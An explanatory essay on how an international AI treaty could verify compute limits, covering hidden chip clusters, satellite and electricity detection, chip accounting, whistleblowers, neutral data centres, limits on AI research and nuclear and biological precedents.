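Inspectors could monitor every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a forbidden training run at an undeclared one. A government can show what its declared chips are doing, but it cannot easily prove that it has no others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes a lot of evidence of different kinds. Searching for that evidence also brings inspectors closer to military secrets.

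### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs:

- stopping known sites from breaking the rules
- bringing every new chip under control
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think chips at known sites and newly made chips would stay manageable even if a violation came to need much less compute. Inspectors monitor each chip at a known site and, if that fails, can have power to the whole building cut. New chips come from a handful of factories, so governments could track each chip or, in the worst case, halt production. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

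Smaller violations are harder to find because they fit into smaller buildings, and there are far more of those to search. The figures for size and cooling equipment below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times assume that the chips train at 40 per cent of their top speed, and are given for the lowest and highest ban thresholds in the four treaty proposals.

| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
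|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

A site that looks like a supermarket could therefore break the lowest limit in a month. Breaking the highest limit within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

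If governments controlled all new chips, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards, which Chinese companies also buy for AI.

### What "not located" means

Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from Epoch AI, whose catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent. The other 17 million are "not located", meaning that Epoch AI has not matched them to particular buildings, but they are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI looked only for facilities large and visible enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Many of the remaining chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners would declare them.

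Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving about 4.5 million whose owners it hasn't identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million, which they use as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A site with 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of that.

Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and the sales records may be out of date. Some smuggled chips could still be listed under a buyer that no longer has them.

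### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images can help find undeclared chips by showing how a building gets rid of heat, though the chips themselves are not visible. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. Cooling towers are not economical below 5 to 10 MW, so this method does not work for smaller sites.

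The 10 MW limit for satellite detection comes from a single experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the software was not tested on data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public research.

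Electricity records provide separate evidence because AI data centres use a large, steady amount of power, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors would need the electricity company's help, and a government could avoid its records by generating power on site. Electricity records work best when combined with evidence of a building's appearance, since a building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 MW around the clock would be worth inspecting.

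A site is harder to find if a government is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Some ways of hiding a site also increase the risk of a leak. A government could put its servers underwater, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built underwater data centres, so it might have to tell one of them about the site.

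### Following chips from factory to scrap

Inspectors can also trace chips to the buildings that house them. Under chip accounting, each government reports where its chips are and who owns them, from manufacture until destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples, using cameras and identification numbers that are hard to fake. Owners of only a few chips could be exempt.

Suppose factory and shipping records show that 1.05 million chips have entered a country, which declares 1 million in use and 30,000 scrapped. Inspectors would have to ask about the other 20,000 and see proof that the 30,000 no longer work. They would also have to check the declared million. If 1 per cent of those chips were missing from their declared locations, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need about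 3,000 checks. The visits would have to be unannounced, or the operator could move chips to fill the gaps.

Chip accounting fails if chips never enter the records. Because Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories, inspectors would need access to those factories as well as TSMC's. Smuggled chips, which are partly a result of American export controls, are another problem. An agreement could let owners declare them without penalty, but the United States would then have to overlook violations of its own controls.

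### Insiders and intelligence

Staff can reveal a secret site of any size. In papers on AI models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them would report it. With a team of 20, the chance would be only 18 per cent. A government could therefore protect its secret by using a few loyal people, and it will need fewer as AI takes over more of the work.

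To improve these odds, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person and let them see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more than money in an authoritarian state.

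Interviews can draw information from people who meant to reveal nothing, because people lying as a group have to keep their stories consistent. Scher lists research into lie detection as an option, although scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse. Their caution seems right, since secret police would want a reliable lie detector at least as much as treaty inspectors would.

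National intelligence agencies can search for undeclared chips without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from such agencies. But a government that publishes its evidence may expose its source, and other governments may not believe an accusation made without evidence.

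Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable for an important agreement to depend on, because a government can choose loyal people and keep the others away from inspectors. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and treat whistleblowing and interviews as full layers of evidence. Harack and colleagues' doubts matter most at a hidden site, where inspectors have no equipment of their own.

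### Six checks with the same blind spot

An agreement could use all six of the layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe, three technical and three human. If each missed 30 per cent of violations, independently of the others, the share that got past all six would be

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 per cent.

The layers are not fully independent. A small, loyal team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence at once. Training spread across thousands of consumer devices would undermine all three technical layers, which focus on AI chips.

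Suppose one violation in ten is so well hidden that each of six layers misses it 80 per cent of the time, while each layer misses about 24 per cent of the rest. Each layer then misses 30 per cent of violations on average, but 2.6 per cent get past all six, about 36 times as many as if all violations were equally hard to detect. A government that can choose how to cheat would choose the well-hidden kind, which escapes all six layers 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶).

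Old chips in a secret building are harder to detect, because nobody has installed taps or power meters there, and chips already sold may have no function that stops them working outside a declared site. Only the three human layers remain, and the combined miss rate rises to almost 3 per cent even if those layers are independent. A 26 per cent chance of success might still deter a government that would lose a great deal if caught, but perhaps not one that expected a decisive advantage from cheating.

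### When inspection reveals military secrets

More intrusive inspections would catch more cheating, but governments may refuse them for reasons unrelated to cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Harack and colleagues draw on, describe a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect a violation, but what they see may help their government attack the inspected country. If no form of inspection satisfies both sides, they may fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to an arms race.

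A government may also refuse an inspection for reasons other than hiding a violation. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that they would expose the security arrangements protecting his rule. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

The conflict would be acute in a data centre that runs a public chatbot on some chips and analyses military intelligence on others. Inspectors would want several kinds of information:

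| What inspectors want | What it could reveal | A safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The location | Where to aim a missile or cyberattack | Separate sites for military work |
| The number of chips | How much compute the armed forces have | One total for all users |
| Power use over time | When military planners are unusually busy | Release after a delay |
| Models, code and data | Intelligence sources and war plans | Tests that output only a verdict |

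Exempting military work from inspection would be the simplest way to protect secrets, but a government could then call a forbidden training run military. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could enter without seeing, for example, new aircraft. Any government can start doing this without an agreement. It would not protect secrets about the computing itself.

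Harack and colleagues suggest housing military chips in data centres built inside containers. Inspectors would check a container and fit monitoring equipment, and the army could then move it to an undisclosed location. The equipment would have to report what the chips were doing without revealing where they were. Inspectors could not use the location test based on a chip's response time, so they would need another way to confirm that the chips had stayed inside.

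### Neutral equipment and a shared data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard. The operator's data centre would produce digital fingerprints of its code and data, then send the encrypted originals to the neutral site. Software there would confirm that the originals matched the fingerprints and run the inspectors' secret tests. Neither side would see the other's information, and only the results would leave the site.

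Confidential Computing functions in some existing chips could produce the fingerprints. This would be quicker to introduce, but each side would again have to trust its rival's chips, and checking an advanced chip's whole structure destroys it.

New network equipment could produce the fingerprints instead. It would not need advanced chips, so the two sides could make it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chips might take only months to develop and install, but they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

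A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 125 bytes of information, far too little to copy a model. But a single result can reveal sensitive information if the secret test checks whether the data mention a particular submarine. The operator therefore has reason to demand to see the tests, while the inspectors have reason to hide them so that the operator cannot prepare. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to check that a secret test does only what its owner claims, though they accept that such checks may never be perfect.

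The neutral site would also hold some of two rival powers' most valuable secrets, so spies would have a very strong reason to target it. It would be sensible to use the site first for commercial models, whose loss would be expensive but would not expose a war plan. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable, but they see only limited prospects for rules on AI in weapons.

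None of this equipment helps at an undeclared building, which inspectors may have to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever used this power, according to Scher. An inspection for AI chips could at least be limited to checking whether the building contains a large number of them, and the host could cover unrelated equipment.

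### Limits on AI research

Better training methods weaken a cap on compute, and can do so quickly. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After a little over three years, it would take fewer than 10,000 chips, and a site that size is near the limit of what satellites can find. If restrictions on research slowed the halving to once every four years, reaching that point would take about 13 years.

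Scher, who also led the strictest of the four treaty proposals, examines whether governments could verify such restrictions. The main difficulty is that some research needs little hardware. He cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the equivalent of eight H100s. The study also expresses this amount as about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s can complete in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

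However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail at a larger scale, and several of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at that scale. A secret project would therefore need more chips to learn which ideas were worth using. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors would have a limited group to watch.

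He lists 28 possible measures. At known AI companies, inspectors could work permanently on site, as American regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could check research code and report only possible violations, without showing the code to people outside the company.

One of the more promising measures is to have inspectors review the code for training runs on large declared clusters, looking for methods that nobody had used before the agreement as signs of forbidden research. A secret team could still invent a better method on eight chips, but it would risk discovery if it used the method on those clusters. The check would not stop the team from training on hidden chips.

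Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The cut would matter less once AI could do the research by itself, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts.

The restrictions also create problems that chip inspections mostly avoid. Governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may investigate, and could use search warrants, monitoring software and undercover operations against critics or harmless research. On this evidence, governments could police research at large known companies fairly well, but could not be confident that no small group was continuing the research elsewhere.

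### The nuclear and biological precedents

Nuclear safeguards show that rivals can accept inspections of a technology that matters to their security. IAEA inspectors compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find, and chip inspectors would do much the same with records of chips. But inspecting declared sites is not enough. Iraq worked secretly on a nuclear weapon in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities, and the scale of the project became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War.

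The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive and can leave traces that inspectors pick up by wiping a wall with a cloth, but a chip leaves no such trace when someone removes it. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The safeguards mainly bind countries without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing would accept from each other.

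The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is closer in that respect, because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. Harack and colleagues note that earlier nuclear arms agreements had relied on each side's own satellites and intelligence. But inspectors could check compliance with the 1987 treaty largely by counting missiles, whereas counting AI chips does not reveal what they are computing.

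The Soviet biological weapons programme is the more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, partly inside institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

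Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet it took more than a decade for an insider of his rank to reach the West. Calculations that treat each employee as an independent chance of a leak can therefore greatly overestimate how likely a leak is. Fear, secrecy and loyalty affect everyone in a programme at once, and many workers may not know its purpose.

The convention had no inspectors, however, so this was not a failure of inspection. According to Harack and colleagues, it had none because the major powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and because effective checks would have exposed trade secrets in the biotechnology industry. Governments that regard AI as decisive would have more reason to insist on inspections, but also more secrets to protect.

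A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, but a large AI training run needs tens of thousands of chips made in a few known factories. A ban on such runs should therefore be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, though a ban on research that needs only eight chips could be just as hard to verify.
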